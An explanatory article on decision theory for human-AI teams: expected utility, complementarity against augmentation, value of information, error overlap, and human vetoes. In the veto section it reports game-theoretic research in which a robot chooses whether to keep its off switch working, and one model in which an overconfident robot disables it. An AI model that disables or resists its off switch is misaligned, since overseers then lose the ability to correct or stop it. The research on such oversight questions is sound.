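# When adding a human to an AI decision process adds utility

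## What does it mean for a human-AI team to add utility?

A human-AI team is a decision process in which both a person and an AI system can affect the final decision. Usually the AI recommends and the person decides. For example, a doctor might plan a patient's care using a program's estimate of how likely the patient is to return to hospital, or a judge might rule on bail using an estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. It is usually also possible to leave the whole decision to the person or give it to the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) state a test for choosing among these three arrangements in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a study of whether AI systems that explain their advice make better partners. They say rational developers will deploy a team only when it "adds utility" to how decisions are made.

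They gave no argument for this, only a citation to the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which contains the classic theorem about expected utility, a standard for choosing among options whose results are uncertain. So the claim applies a general rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility, with the team as one of the options. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating each option's expected utility.

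### Expected utility

An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where A is the option and o runs over the outcomes. We then subtract the option's cost from the total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 8 for staying dry without it and 2 for getting wet, the walker would rank the three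 outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for carrying it, so the walker should leave it. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to make the decision. Similarly, a developer who knows only that right decisions are better than wrong ones, and that using less expert time is better than using more, cannot yet choose between processes. She also has to know how much expert time one avoided error is worth.

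Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed where such numbers could come from. Suppose somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday (the example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015)). Suppose also that she would be equally happy with Bangkok for certain or with a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. Then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. According to the theorem, her choices among lotteries fit the maximisation of expected utility exactly when her preferences meet four conditions:

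- Completeness: she can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome that she ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good to her.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does after somebody mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

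The economist Maurice Allais described pairs of gambles in which many people violate independence without seeming irrational, because they give extra weight to a sure thing. This seems less of a worry for a developer who will make thousands of similar decisions than for a person who faces one large gamble, because the developer's average result will be close to the expected value.

Two other limits of the theorem matter more here. First, it takes the probabilities as given, as in a fair lottery, whereas a developer has to estimate how often each arrangement will err. (The statistician Leonard Savage later extended the theory to choices based on a person's own degrees of belief.) Second, it covers only a single agent's utilities, so it provides no way to add a doctor's utility to a patient's. "Adds utility" must therefore mean utility according to the developer's preferences. Those preferences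 can include other people's welfare, but a developer who counts the staff's workload may reach a different answer from one who ignores it.

### Three options and their costs

An organisation should deploy a human-AI team only if EU(team) is greater than both EU(AI alone) and EU(human alone), where each figure is the value of the decisions minus the cost of making them. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, apply the same test to clinicians and software engineers who work with AI. An organisation should keep the joint workflow only if its average gains over the human alone and over the AI alone both exceed margins the organisation has set (zero, if it merely wants the best of the three). A large gain over one alternative does not make up for a shortfall against the other.

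Suppose an AI alone gets 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a human alone gets 800 right. If only accuracy mattered, the developer could rule out using the human alone and ask whether a team would get more than 850 right.

Costs move that mark. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, use a simple payoff scheme in which a correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses a penalty of at least 1, and the person's effort on a case has a price of its own. Suppose the penalty is 1, the effort costs 0.05 per case, and the person in the team works on every case. The AI alone then earns 850 − 150 = 700. A team that gets t decisions right earns t − (1,000 − t) − 50, which passes 700 only when t is above 875. The first 25 extra correct decisions merely pay for the labour. Other prices give other marks:

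| Penalty per error | Human effort per case | AI alone | Human alone | Correct decisions the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 700 | 550 | more than 875 |
| 9 | 0.05 | −500 | −1,050 | more than 855 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 700 | 100 | more than 1,100 |

When errors are expensive, a few corrections justify a person's salary. The bottom row uses the prices from the main experiments by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues. At those prices, even a flawless team would do worse than the AI alone if the person worked on every case, because the team would need 1,100 correct decisions out of 1,000 to match the AI. The team can avoid this loss if the person works on only some of the cases, and their model does allow the person to accept the AI's answer at no cost.

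### Complementarity and augmentation

Researchers judge human-AI teams by two standards. A team achieves complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines this in terms of error. The team's total error, on whatever measure suits the task, must be lower than both the human's and the AI's. Augmentation, the weaker standard, requires the team to do better than the human alone, but not necessarily better than the AI.

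*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which calls complementarity "synergy", describes an experiment that shows how much augmentation and complementarity can differ. The experimenters gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the human alone reached 55% accuracy, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%. On pictures of birds, the human alone reached 81%, the AI alone 73% and the team 90%. Augmentation was larger for the reviews (14 points against 9), but on that task the AI would have done better without the person. Even a large improvement over the unaided human is therefore a poor guide to whether the team is the best option.

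The same thing can happen with the 1,000 decisions. Suppose the team gets 830 right, compared with 800 for the unaided human and 850 for the AI alone. An evaluator who compares the team only with the human will correctly report that it gets 30 more right. A developer who deploys the team because of that report gets 20 fewer correct decisions than the AI would have made alone, and also pays for the human's time. If the developer is free to automate, a study that reports only augmentation can't justify using the team, because it doesn't include the AI's score alone.

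Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The choice is then between the human alone and the team, so the team only has to beat the human, which it can still fail to do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation before deciding on cash bail. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The formula alone made significantly more errors than the judge when the researchers scored decisions against missed court dates or new violent crime. If accuracy and cost were the only considerations, the rule would favour the human alone there, since the tool costs something to run and did not measurably improve accuracy.

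Complementarity comes closer than augmentation to answering the developer's question, but it doesn't fully answer it. Ferrario and colleagues object that it is a yes-or-no label that ignores both the size of the gain and the burden of achieving it. They propose taking the team's gain over its better member and subtracting the burden of the interaction, converted into the same units at a rate the institution chooses. In their example, an examiner in a forensic laboratory and a speaker-recognition tool compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The two usually agree, and together they do slightly better than either alone. But each extra round of checking takes up the examiner's scarce time, requires documentation that can withstand cross-examination, and delays hearings. Although the team is complementary, its gain may not justify the extra work and delay.

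### What earlier studies had compared

Many papers on explainable AI had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendation. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues went back to those papers and compared the performance of the AI alone with that of the human alone and the human-AI team.

| Task | Measure | Human alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews (2019 study) | Accuracy | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
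| Deceptive reviews (2020 study) | Accuracy | 54.6% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Income category | Accuracy | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Nutrition | Accuracy | 46% | 74% | 75% |
| Low blood oxygen in surgery | AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Loan defaults | Forecast score, rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.682 | 1 |
| House prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

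An eighth study, on trivia questions, gave no exact figure for the AI but described it as better than top players. In every row the team beat the person, but the AI alone would have beaten the team. Adding the person lowered accuracy by more than 12 points on deceptive reviews but by only one point on nutrition, a loss small enough that some other benefit could outweigh it.

The selection of rows, if anything, favours the teams, because when a paper contained several experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose one in which human and AI were most evenly matched. They found one possible exception to the pattern, a 2005 study of book recommendations. They attributed the pattern to the AI systems mostly being much more accurate than the people, which left little room for a person to catch a mistake. When they matched the two accuracies in their own experiments, the teams did beat both members. The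 table is good evidence that researchers had been using the wrong comparison, but weaker evidence about teams in general, because it covers a few tasks and the systems of that time.

Results for the AI alone are still usually missing. In the latest pooled analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 of 1,955 measured effects came with one. When available, this result can change the conclusion about whether the team adds utility, in either direction. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas, with 8,723 readings in six settings. In all six, assisted clinicians scored better than unassisted ones but worse than the AI alone, by roughly two to three standard errors each time. By contrast, on a coding benchmark they cite that was designed for collaboration, the AI agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, the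 human alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%.

### What the two accuracies leave open

Even if the developer has settled what an error and an hour of the human's time cost, and knows that the AI gets 850 of the 1,000 decisions right and the human 800, she still can't tell whether to build the team.

How much a human who gets 800 of 1,000 cases right can add to an AI that gets 850 right depends on which cases each gets wrong. If the human is wrong on all 150 cases that the AI gets wrong, and on 50 others, the human has no correction to offer, and a team that always adopts one member's answer can get at most 850 right. If the human is right on all 150, the same kind of team could get as many as 1,000 right, because at least one member is right on every case. Bansal and colleagues likewise note that evenly matched partners may still be a bad pair if they make the same mistakes.

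Even if the human knows better on many of those 150 cases, a person or a rule still has to recognise them before anyone knows the right answer. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) accounts for both considerations by modelling team performance using the two members' accuracies, the correlation between their errors, and how well each member's confidence tracks being right.

The developer also has a practical reason to find these things out early. As Khosravi and Huo point out, an organisation that runs a team sees only the team's results. To learn what the human or the AI would have decided alone, it has to run the same cases again and pay for the expert's time or the computing.

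## When is a human's judgement worth having?

A person's opinion about a case is a piece of information, like a blood test. The standard measure of its value in statistics and economics is how much better a decision-maker would do with it than without it, if she made the best possible use of it. For a human-AI team, this value is an upper limit on how much the person can improve the team's decisions. If the limit is zero, a better interface or more training won't help.

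### The marginal value of the human

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal S as the largest fall in expected loss that it makes possible:

v(S) = (lowest expected loss with no signal) − (lowest expected loss with S)

Loss here is utility with the sign reversed. The first term is the loss from the best fixed decision, such as treating nobody. The second is the loss from the best rule for turning the signal into a decision. The value can't be negative, because one available rule is to ignore the signal.

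A developer who already has the AI needs to know the marginal value of the human, which is v(H,A) − v(A), where A is the AI's output, H is the human's judgement, v(H,A) is the value of having both, and v(A) is the value of having the AI's output alone.

In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the AI gets 850 right and the human gets 800. Suppose that the correct answer is yes in half of them, and that each member errs equally often on the yes cases and the no cases. Somebody with no information would get 500 right, so the AI's answers are worth 350 correct decisions and the human's are worth 300. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the human is right on 80% of the cases the AI gets right and on 80% of the cases it gets wrong. They then disagree on 290 cases, of which the AI gets 170 right and the human gets 120. If the developer knows only the two answers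 in each case, her best rule is to follow the AI whenever they disagree. She then gets 850 right, the same as without the human, so the human's marginal value is zero.

Most papers on human-AI teams instead measure what the AI adds to the human, v(H,A) − v(H), which is also how Amin and colleagues define marginal value. In the example, the AI adds 50 correct decisions to the human's 800. The AI's marginal value minus the human's is always v(A) − v(H), so when the AI is the better decision-maker on its own, it adds more to the human than the human adds to it. Like augmentation, the usual measure suits an organisation that has already decided to keep the human, but not a developer who is free to automate.

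*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the decision to automate should often depend on whether human judgement can improve the best algorithm that is feasible to deploy, rather than on whether humans beat a particular algorithm on average. An expert can therefore do worse than an algorithm on average and still be worth consulting. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a statistical test of whether an expert's decisions still help to predict the outcome after accounting for all the data an algorithm could use. The test gave strong evidence that doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding were using valuable information that the standard screening tool did not capture.

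### Why free information can't hurt an ideal decision-maker

In the example above, the human's opinion was useless but harmless. A theorem guarantees that such an opinion does no harm, under conditions that matter for real teams. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967, and Brian Skyrms restates it in *The Value of Knowledge*. In the proof, someone can either choose an act now or first see the result of a free experiment. If she waits, she can pick the best act for each result instead of a single act for all of them. Waiting can't be worse in expectation, because she could still pick the same act every time, and it is strictly better if some result that might occur would lead her to a better act.

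In the umbrella example, a forecast can be valuable or worthless to the walker. With a 60% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it at home was worth 4. A free and perfect forecast would let her carry it only on wet days, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, so the forecast is worth 2. Now suppose a weaker forecaster predicts "dry" half the time, and the chance of rain is 52% after "dry" and 68% after "rain". Leaving the umbrella at home is worth only 4.8 even after "dry", so she carries it whatever the forecast. This forecast is therefore worth nothing to her, even though it gives her some information about the weather.

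Before Good, Frank Ramsey wrote down a version of this result in unpublished notes from the 1920s, which Skyrms later found, and Leonard Savage proved another in 1954. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to evidence that leaves the decision-maker unsure of what she has learned, as many expert opinions do. Ronald Howard argued in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that the value of information depends on the decision's stakes as well as on the probabilities.

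*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source of information, or "experiment", α more informative than another, β, if in every decision problem a statistician with α can match any expected losses she could attain with β. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever she could reproduce the results of β from those of α, adding randomness if necessary. (The converse is also true, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains.) Someone who has both the human's and the AI's answers can reproduce the AI's alone by ignoring the human's, so an ideal user does at least as well with both, however serious each kind of error is.

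Blackwell's test often can't rank the human against the AI, though, because which one is better can depend entirely on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the human's 800 correct answers consist of 495 of the 500 yes cases and 305 of the 500 no cases. If all errors are equally bad, the AI is better. If a missed yes is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the human's answers lead to a loss of 5 × 20 + 195 = 295. The AI's answers can't get the loss below 500. When the AI answers no, there is still a 15% chance that the right answer is yes, so the best policy is to answer yes to everything, which gives 500 false alarms.

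### Information that never changes the decision

Whether an opinion is worth having also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the simpler case, the two members err independently, and each errs equally often whether the right answer is yes or no. The chance that the AI is right then rises from 85% to about 96% when the human agrees with it, and falls to about 59% when the human disagrees. The human's opinion is very informative, but 59% is still above half, so the developer sticks with the AI if all errors are equally bad.

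Now suppose a missed yes is five times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should then answer yes whenever the chance of yes is above one in six. When the AI answers no and the human answers yes, that chance is 41%, so she should switch to yes. This happens in 145 cases. Switching prevents 60 misses but adds 85 false alarms, which reduces the total loss by 60 × 5 − 85 = 215, from 450 to 235. The human and the AI make the same mistakes as before, but the greater weight on misses raises the human's marginal value from zero to almost half the loss from the AI's errors.

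*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives a way to audit teams of humans and AIs. For each case, the audit takes the action that looks best given the AI's output alone and measures how much worse that action is than the best available one once the human's opinion is known. The paper calls this loss "boundary regret". Averaged over the opinions the human might give, it equals the value of consulting the human, a result the paper proves and checks with the proof-verification program Lean. If no possible opinion would make another action better, consulting the human has zero value, however much the opinions improve the forecast.

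They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with a standard image classifier and five radiologists who had each looked for five conditions, which made 25 radiologist-condition pairs. When all errors counted equally, the more a radiologist's reading improved the classifier's forecast in a case, the more valuable it tended to be for the decision. The rank correlation averaged 0.48 and was positive in all 25 pairs. When a miss counted five times as much as a false alarm, the average correlation was about zero (−0.05). When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, the radiologist's reading had any estimated value in only 7 of the 25 pairs. Even among the tenth of cases in which radiologist and classifier disagreed most, it had no value in 97.4%.

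These numbers depend on estimated probabilities, and in simulations, shifting the estimates in one direction could make worthless opinions look valuable. The X-ray study also treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth, so some of each reader's apparent expertise may be habits shared with colleagues. Neither problem affects the main point, which is arithmetic. An audit like the one of the bleeding patients can show that doctors have information an algorithm lacks, but it can't show whether that information is worth having until somebody specifies the available actions and how bad each error would be.

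### When the guarantee fails

Real people sometimes make decisions worse, so some assumption of the theorem must fail in those cases. Skyrms sets out several of the theorem's assumptions. One is that the information is free, but a person's time isn't. Another is that the decision-maker is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option.

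Ideal use is hard even for people without that compulsion. Amin and colleagues point out that it requires knowing how reliable the human and the AI each are, when they tend to agree, and which is more likely to be right in which circumstances. They show that, for some common measures of loss, a person's gain from an AI's advice equals the advice's marginal value minus a penalty for using it badly, and that the penalty can be larger than the marginal value.

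The theorem also assumes that gathering the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is dry and so uses it up. Human review can also change the situation. If loan applicants learn that a person reads the borderline applications, some will start tailoring their applications to that reader, and her past record will become a poor guide to how well she spots bad risks. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases like this, where gathering information may change how other parties act.

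Finally, whoever uses the information has to want what the developer wants. This is easy to overlook because the theorem is about a single decision-maker. In most teams, the human makes the final decision and may weigh the outcomes differently than the developer does. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans issued might use an AI's forecasts very well for her own purposes and still lower the bank's expected utility.

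*Can free evidence be bad* shows that the guarantee doesn't extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities, at least under the plausible decision theories currently available for them. This exception is exotic, and the ordinary failures matter more for most teams.

### Complements and substitutes

A second opinion can also be worth much more than you would expect from its track record. Amin and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. In a population of a million, the AI flags 700 of the 1,000 people who are ill and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are healthy, so only 6.5% of the people it flags are ill. If treatment is justified only when illness is more likely than not, the AI's flag never justifies it, so the AI has no value when used alone,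 and neither does the doctor.

Now suppose that doctor and AI rely on different evidence, so that, among the ill and among the healthy, a flag from one makes a flag from the other no more likely. Both will flag 490 of the ill people but only about 100 of the healthy ones, and the probability of illness after two flags is 83.1%. If treating an ill person gains 1 and treating a healthy person loses 1, the two together are worth about 390 per million people. All of that is the doctor's marginal value, because the AI alone was worth nothing. (By the same reasoning it is all the AI's marginal value too.)

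Signals like these are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Equivalently, each is worth more when the other is available. Substitutes are worth less together than the sum. *When are signals complements or substitutes* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) uses a stricter definition, under which the relation has to hold in every decision problem. The looser definition is enough for a developer with one decision to make. In the example of 1,000 decisions with equal error costs, the human and the AI were substitutes, since they were worth 350 correct decisions together and 300 and 350 separately.

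The result in the disease example depends heavily on the independence assumption. If the doctor also flagged half of the healthy people whom the AI flags, perhaps because the same harmless shadow misleads both, they would both flag 490 ill people and 4,995 healthy ones. The probability of illness given two flags would then be about 9%, and the doctor's opinion would be worthless again, even though she would be as accurate on her own as before. Amin and colleagues prove that an AI's marginal value can be any multiple of its standalone value, from zero upwards. The definitions are symmetrical, so the same holds for a human, and we can't infer how much a person would add from their score on a test taken alone.

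It helps to ask where the person's information comes from. Amin and colleagues model the world as a large pool of small cues, some of which the AI can use and some of which it can't, such as things a doctor notices at the bedside. Suppose the AI uses 60 cues and the doctor uses 30, 24 of which the AI also uses. The doctor then has only 6 cues that the AI lacks. As the AI improves and uses more of the cues available to it, the doctor's advantage shrinks towards the cues the AI can't access. That advantage can shrink too, if somebody installs a new sensor or starts recording what used to go unrecorded. On this model, a person who reads the same records better than the current AI is more likely to lose their advantage than one who sees something the AI never receives.

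### The human veto

Many organisations let a person veto what an AI proposes, which is a simple way of using that person's information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a model of when a veto is useful. In the model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The paper examines when such a robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, but a developer deciding whether to include a veto faces the same calculation.

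If the human allows exactly the actions that are good for her, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is the same as the argument for the value of free information, since the robot learns from the human's choice whether the action is good.

Suppose an AI proposes an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without a veto has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. A perfect veto removes the bad actions and raises this to 8. Imperfect vetoes do less well:

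| Veto | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Fairly reliable | 10% | 30% | 6 |
| Overcautious | 40% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 2 |

Catching all the bad actions would gain 4, and blocking all the good ones would lose 8. The veto therefore helps only if the share of bad actions it catches is more than twice the share of good actions it blocks. The overcautious reviewer catches 70% of the bad actions but blocks 40% of the good ones, so the team does worse than it would with no veto.

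This doesn't contradict the theorem. The actions that the overcautious reviewer blocks are still worth taking on average, because for every 100 proposals, blocking forgoes gains of 320 and avoids losses of 280. An ideal decision-maker who heard the objection as advice would go ahead anyway and keep her expected value of 4. The reviewer's opinion is worthless to her, but it does harm only when it is binding.

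Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case in which the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting for the human is then

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

Responsiveness means how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better. The second term is the utility that would be lost if the human's interventions had nothing to do with the action's merits, like lightning striking the robot. Oversight is therefore worth most when the AI is very unsure and the human's interventions depend closely on how much good or harm the action would do. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is at the other extreme. The car should have little doubt about what to do and the toddler can't correct it, so giving the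 toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

An overconfident AI will therefore underestimate what its overseer is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the human sends the robot information about her preferences. If she is less than fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off-switch. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against just making the machine less certain, because a machine that is less confident than its evidence warrants gets less done. In their model, the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty is accurate. They also treat the human's response as the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot has other sources, such as her past decisions, her veto may add less.

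### Measuring what one agent adds to another

So far we have assumed that the probabilities are known. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate the value of added information from records of past decisions. They fit one statistical model that predicts the outcome from an agent's decisions alone, and another that predicts it from those decisions and a further signal. For each case, they find the best action under each model's prediction, then average the difference in payoff between the two actions across cases. The agent can be the human and the signal the AI's prediction, or the other way round, so the method can estimate the marginal value of either one.

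Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts anything about real teams in a preregistered experiment with 421 Americans, who earned a bonus for guessing house prices accurately. Each participant saw 12 houses from Ames, Iowa, guessed every price from six features, and then revised the guesses with the help of an AI. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and had rescaled values, so that people could hardly interpret them. The researchers trained one AI on all six features, with noise added to limit its accuracy, and another on only the four features that people could interpret. The two were almost equally accurate, but the six-feature AI's predictions contained more information that people lacked.

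| | Six-feature AI | Four-feature AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's average error alone | 14.30% | 14.51% |
| Estimated information added to the human (points of error) | 4.61 | 2.00 |
| Fall in people's error, all conditions (points) | 6.24 | 5.96 |
| Fall in people's error with the new explanation (points) | 6.94 | 5.31 |

The measure ranked the two AIs correctly, but the difference in results over all conditions was small. The six-feature AI offered more than twice as much new information as the other AI, yet it improved people's guesses by only 0.28 points more, with overlapping 95% intervals. The gap widened to 1.63 points when the display also highlighted the features that contributed most to the new information in the AI's prediction. With the six-feature AI, people's error fell by 6.94 points with this highlighting, 5.88 with a standard explanation and 5.96 with no explanation. People seem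 to have needed help finding the extra information.

(The falls in error are larger than the estimated information because they start from different places. The estimate starts from the best use anyone could make of people's unaided guesses, after correcting any systematic bias, and the experiment starts from the guesses themselves.)

The experiment is good evidence that two equally accurate AIs can differ in how much they help people, though Guo and colleagues deliberately built in the difference and describe the study as a proof of concept. It provides little evidence about whether to keep the human, because it compares assisted people with unassisted ones. Their reanalysis of an earlier study of deepfake videos is more relevant to that question. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, and people's own judgements contained about 15%. After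 people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, so more than half of the information in the predictions was lost.

Guo and colleagues also applied the measure to chest X-rays, using five image models and radiologists' written reports, with blood tests for heart problems as the truth. Every model added information to the reports, and the reports added information to every model, so the radiologists had a positive marginal value on this measure. But they scored probability forecasts by squared error, under which any information that changes the probability of the outcome has some value. A hospital deciding whether to treat might find, as Shah and colleagues did with their radiologists, that much of the same information never changes its decision.

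## How does the overlap of errors limit what a team can gain?

A person can correct an AI only on cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right. To count those cases, a developer needs the human's and the AI's separate answers to the same questions. In the running example, the AI gets 850 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and the human gets 800. Both of these tables fit those scores:

| Table A | Human right | Human wrong |
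|---|---|---|
| AI right | 700 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 50 |

| Table B | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 795 | 55 |
| AI wrong | 5 | 145 |

A team's ceiling is the accuracy it would reach if it always followed whichever member was right. Such a team fails only when both members are wrong, so the ceiling is 950 correct decisions in Table A and 855 in Table B. The human could correct 100 of the AI's errors in Table A but only 5 in Table B.

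*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the cases that only the human gets right the "opportunity" and the cases that only the AI gets right the "risk". The most a team can gain over its better member is the smaller of the two, which is the opportunity when the AI is the better member.

This can settle the developer's question early. If a correct decision earns 1 and an error loses 1, each correction is worth 2, so it takes 25 corrections to offset the cost of a human who works on all 1,000 cases at 0.05 each. The team then has to get more than 875 decisions right to beat the AI alone, or more than 855 if an error loses 9. In Table B, the team can't pass either threshold, however well it is run. In Table A, the team could get up to 100 more decisions right than the AI alone, and 26 would be enough to pass the higher threshold.

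### From correlation to ceiling

The ceiling is 100% minus the share of cases on which both members are wrong. With these accuracies, it can range from 85% to 100%, depending on how many of the AI's 150 errors the human shares. If the errors were independent, both members would be wrong on 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases, and the ceiling would be 97%.

The error correlation measures how far a pair departs from independence:

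error correlation = (share both wrong − e × f) / √(e(1 − e) × f(1 − f))

Here e and f are the two error rates. Table A gives (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.143, or about 0.14, and Table B gives about 0.8. For these two accuracies, the formula rearranges to

ceiling = 0.97 − 0.143 × error correlation

so each extra 0.1 of correlation costs about 14 correct decisions in 1,000. The correlation can't reach 1 here, because the human makes 50 more errors than the AI. Its maximum is 0.84, when the human is wrong on every case the AI gets wrong. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore nearly as bad as it can get.

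The ceiling is what the team would achieve if somebody always knew whether to follow the human or the AI, so a high ceiling doesn't mean that the human is worth having. With independent errors that are all equally bad, the ceiling is 970, but the human's marginal value was zero when the developer knew only the two answers.

### Why a less accurate human can still help

Suppose the developer replaces the human with someone who gets only 600 decisions right but whose errors are independent of the AI's. This person is right on 60% of the AI's 150 errors, or 90 of them, so the ceiling is 940. The human in Table B gets 800 decisions right but could correct only 5 of the AI's errors. The possible gain depends on how often the human is right when the AI is wrong. Bansal and colleagues likewise note that a teammate with low accuracy may be valuable if their errors are independent.

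If the human is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, a team that only chooses between their two answers can't beat the AI. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this overlap was more likely in the earlier studies of explanations, where the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. A very accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to correct. If it is right 98% of the time, even a flawless partner can raise accuracy by only two percentage points.

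The ceiling applies to teams that choose one member's answer. Ferrario (2026) gives a short proof in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. The chosen answer in each case can't be more accurate than the better of the two answers, so the team's average accuracy can't exceed the average accuracy of those better answers.

A team that blends its members' answers can sometimes exceed this limit. If a house is worth $300,000, and the human estimates $320,000 and the AI $290,000, the average of $305,000 is closer than either. Ferrario shows that this can't happen on yes-or-no questions if the members give probabilities and the team settles on one in between. If the right answer is yes and the members give it 60% and 70%, no compromise is better than 70%. A team could go beyond both by treating their agreement as extra evidence. For instance, multiplying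 the odds gives about 78%. That would be a better forecast, but the team's answer would still be yes, so it wouldn't get any more decisions right.

### How far apart can the two accuracies be?

In most teams, both the person and the AI system can report how sure they are of their answers. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) combines answers and confidence in a statistical model, and uses it to work out how much two partners can differ in accuracy before pairing them stops helping.

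In their task, a person and an image-recognition network each assign one of 16 labels, such as "bear" or "oven", to a distorted photograph. The model assumes that each member of this team has a hidden score for every label, and that the correct label tends to score highest. I'll use "signal strength" to mean the size of the correct label's advantage relative to the random noise in a member's scores. The noise in the two members' scores has correlation ρ, so a picture that misleads the person may also mislead the network toward the same wrong label.

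The network outputs a probability for each of the 16 labels. The person gives only one label and a confidence of low, medium or high, which the model treats as a rough reading of the hidden score for that label. From images with known answers, the model learns how closely each member's confidence tracks the truth and how correlated the two members are. For a new image, it picks the most probable label given both members' answers. It can therefore choose a confident "dog" from the network over a hesitant "cat" from the person, or a confident label from the person over a hesitant one from the network.

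Steyvers and colleagues show that the pair's accuracy then depends on a single combined strength, r:

accuracy = ∫ Φ(x)^(L − 1) × φ(x − r) dx

L is the number of labels, φ is the standard bell curve, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The integral is the probability that the correct label's combined score beats the scores of all L − 1 wrong labels. If the human's strength is h and the machine's is m, measured on the same scale, then

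r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

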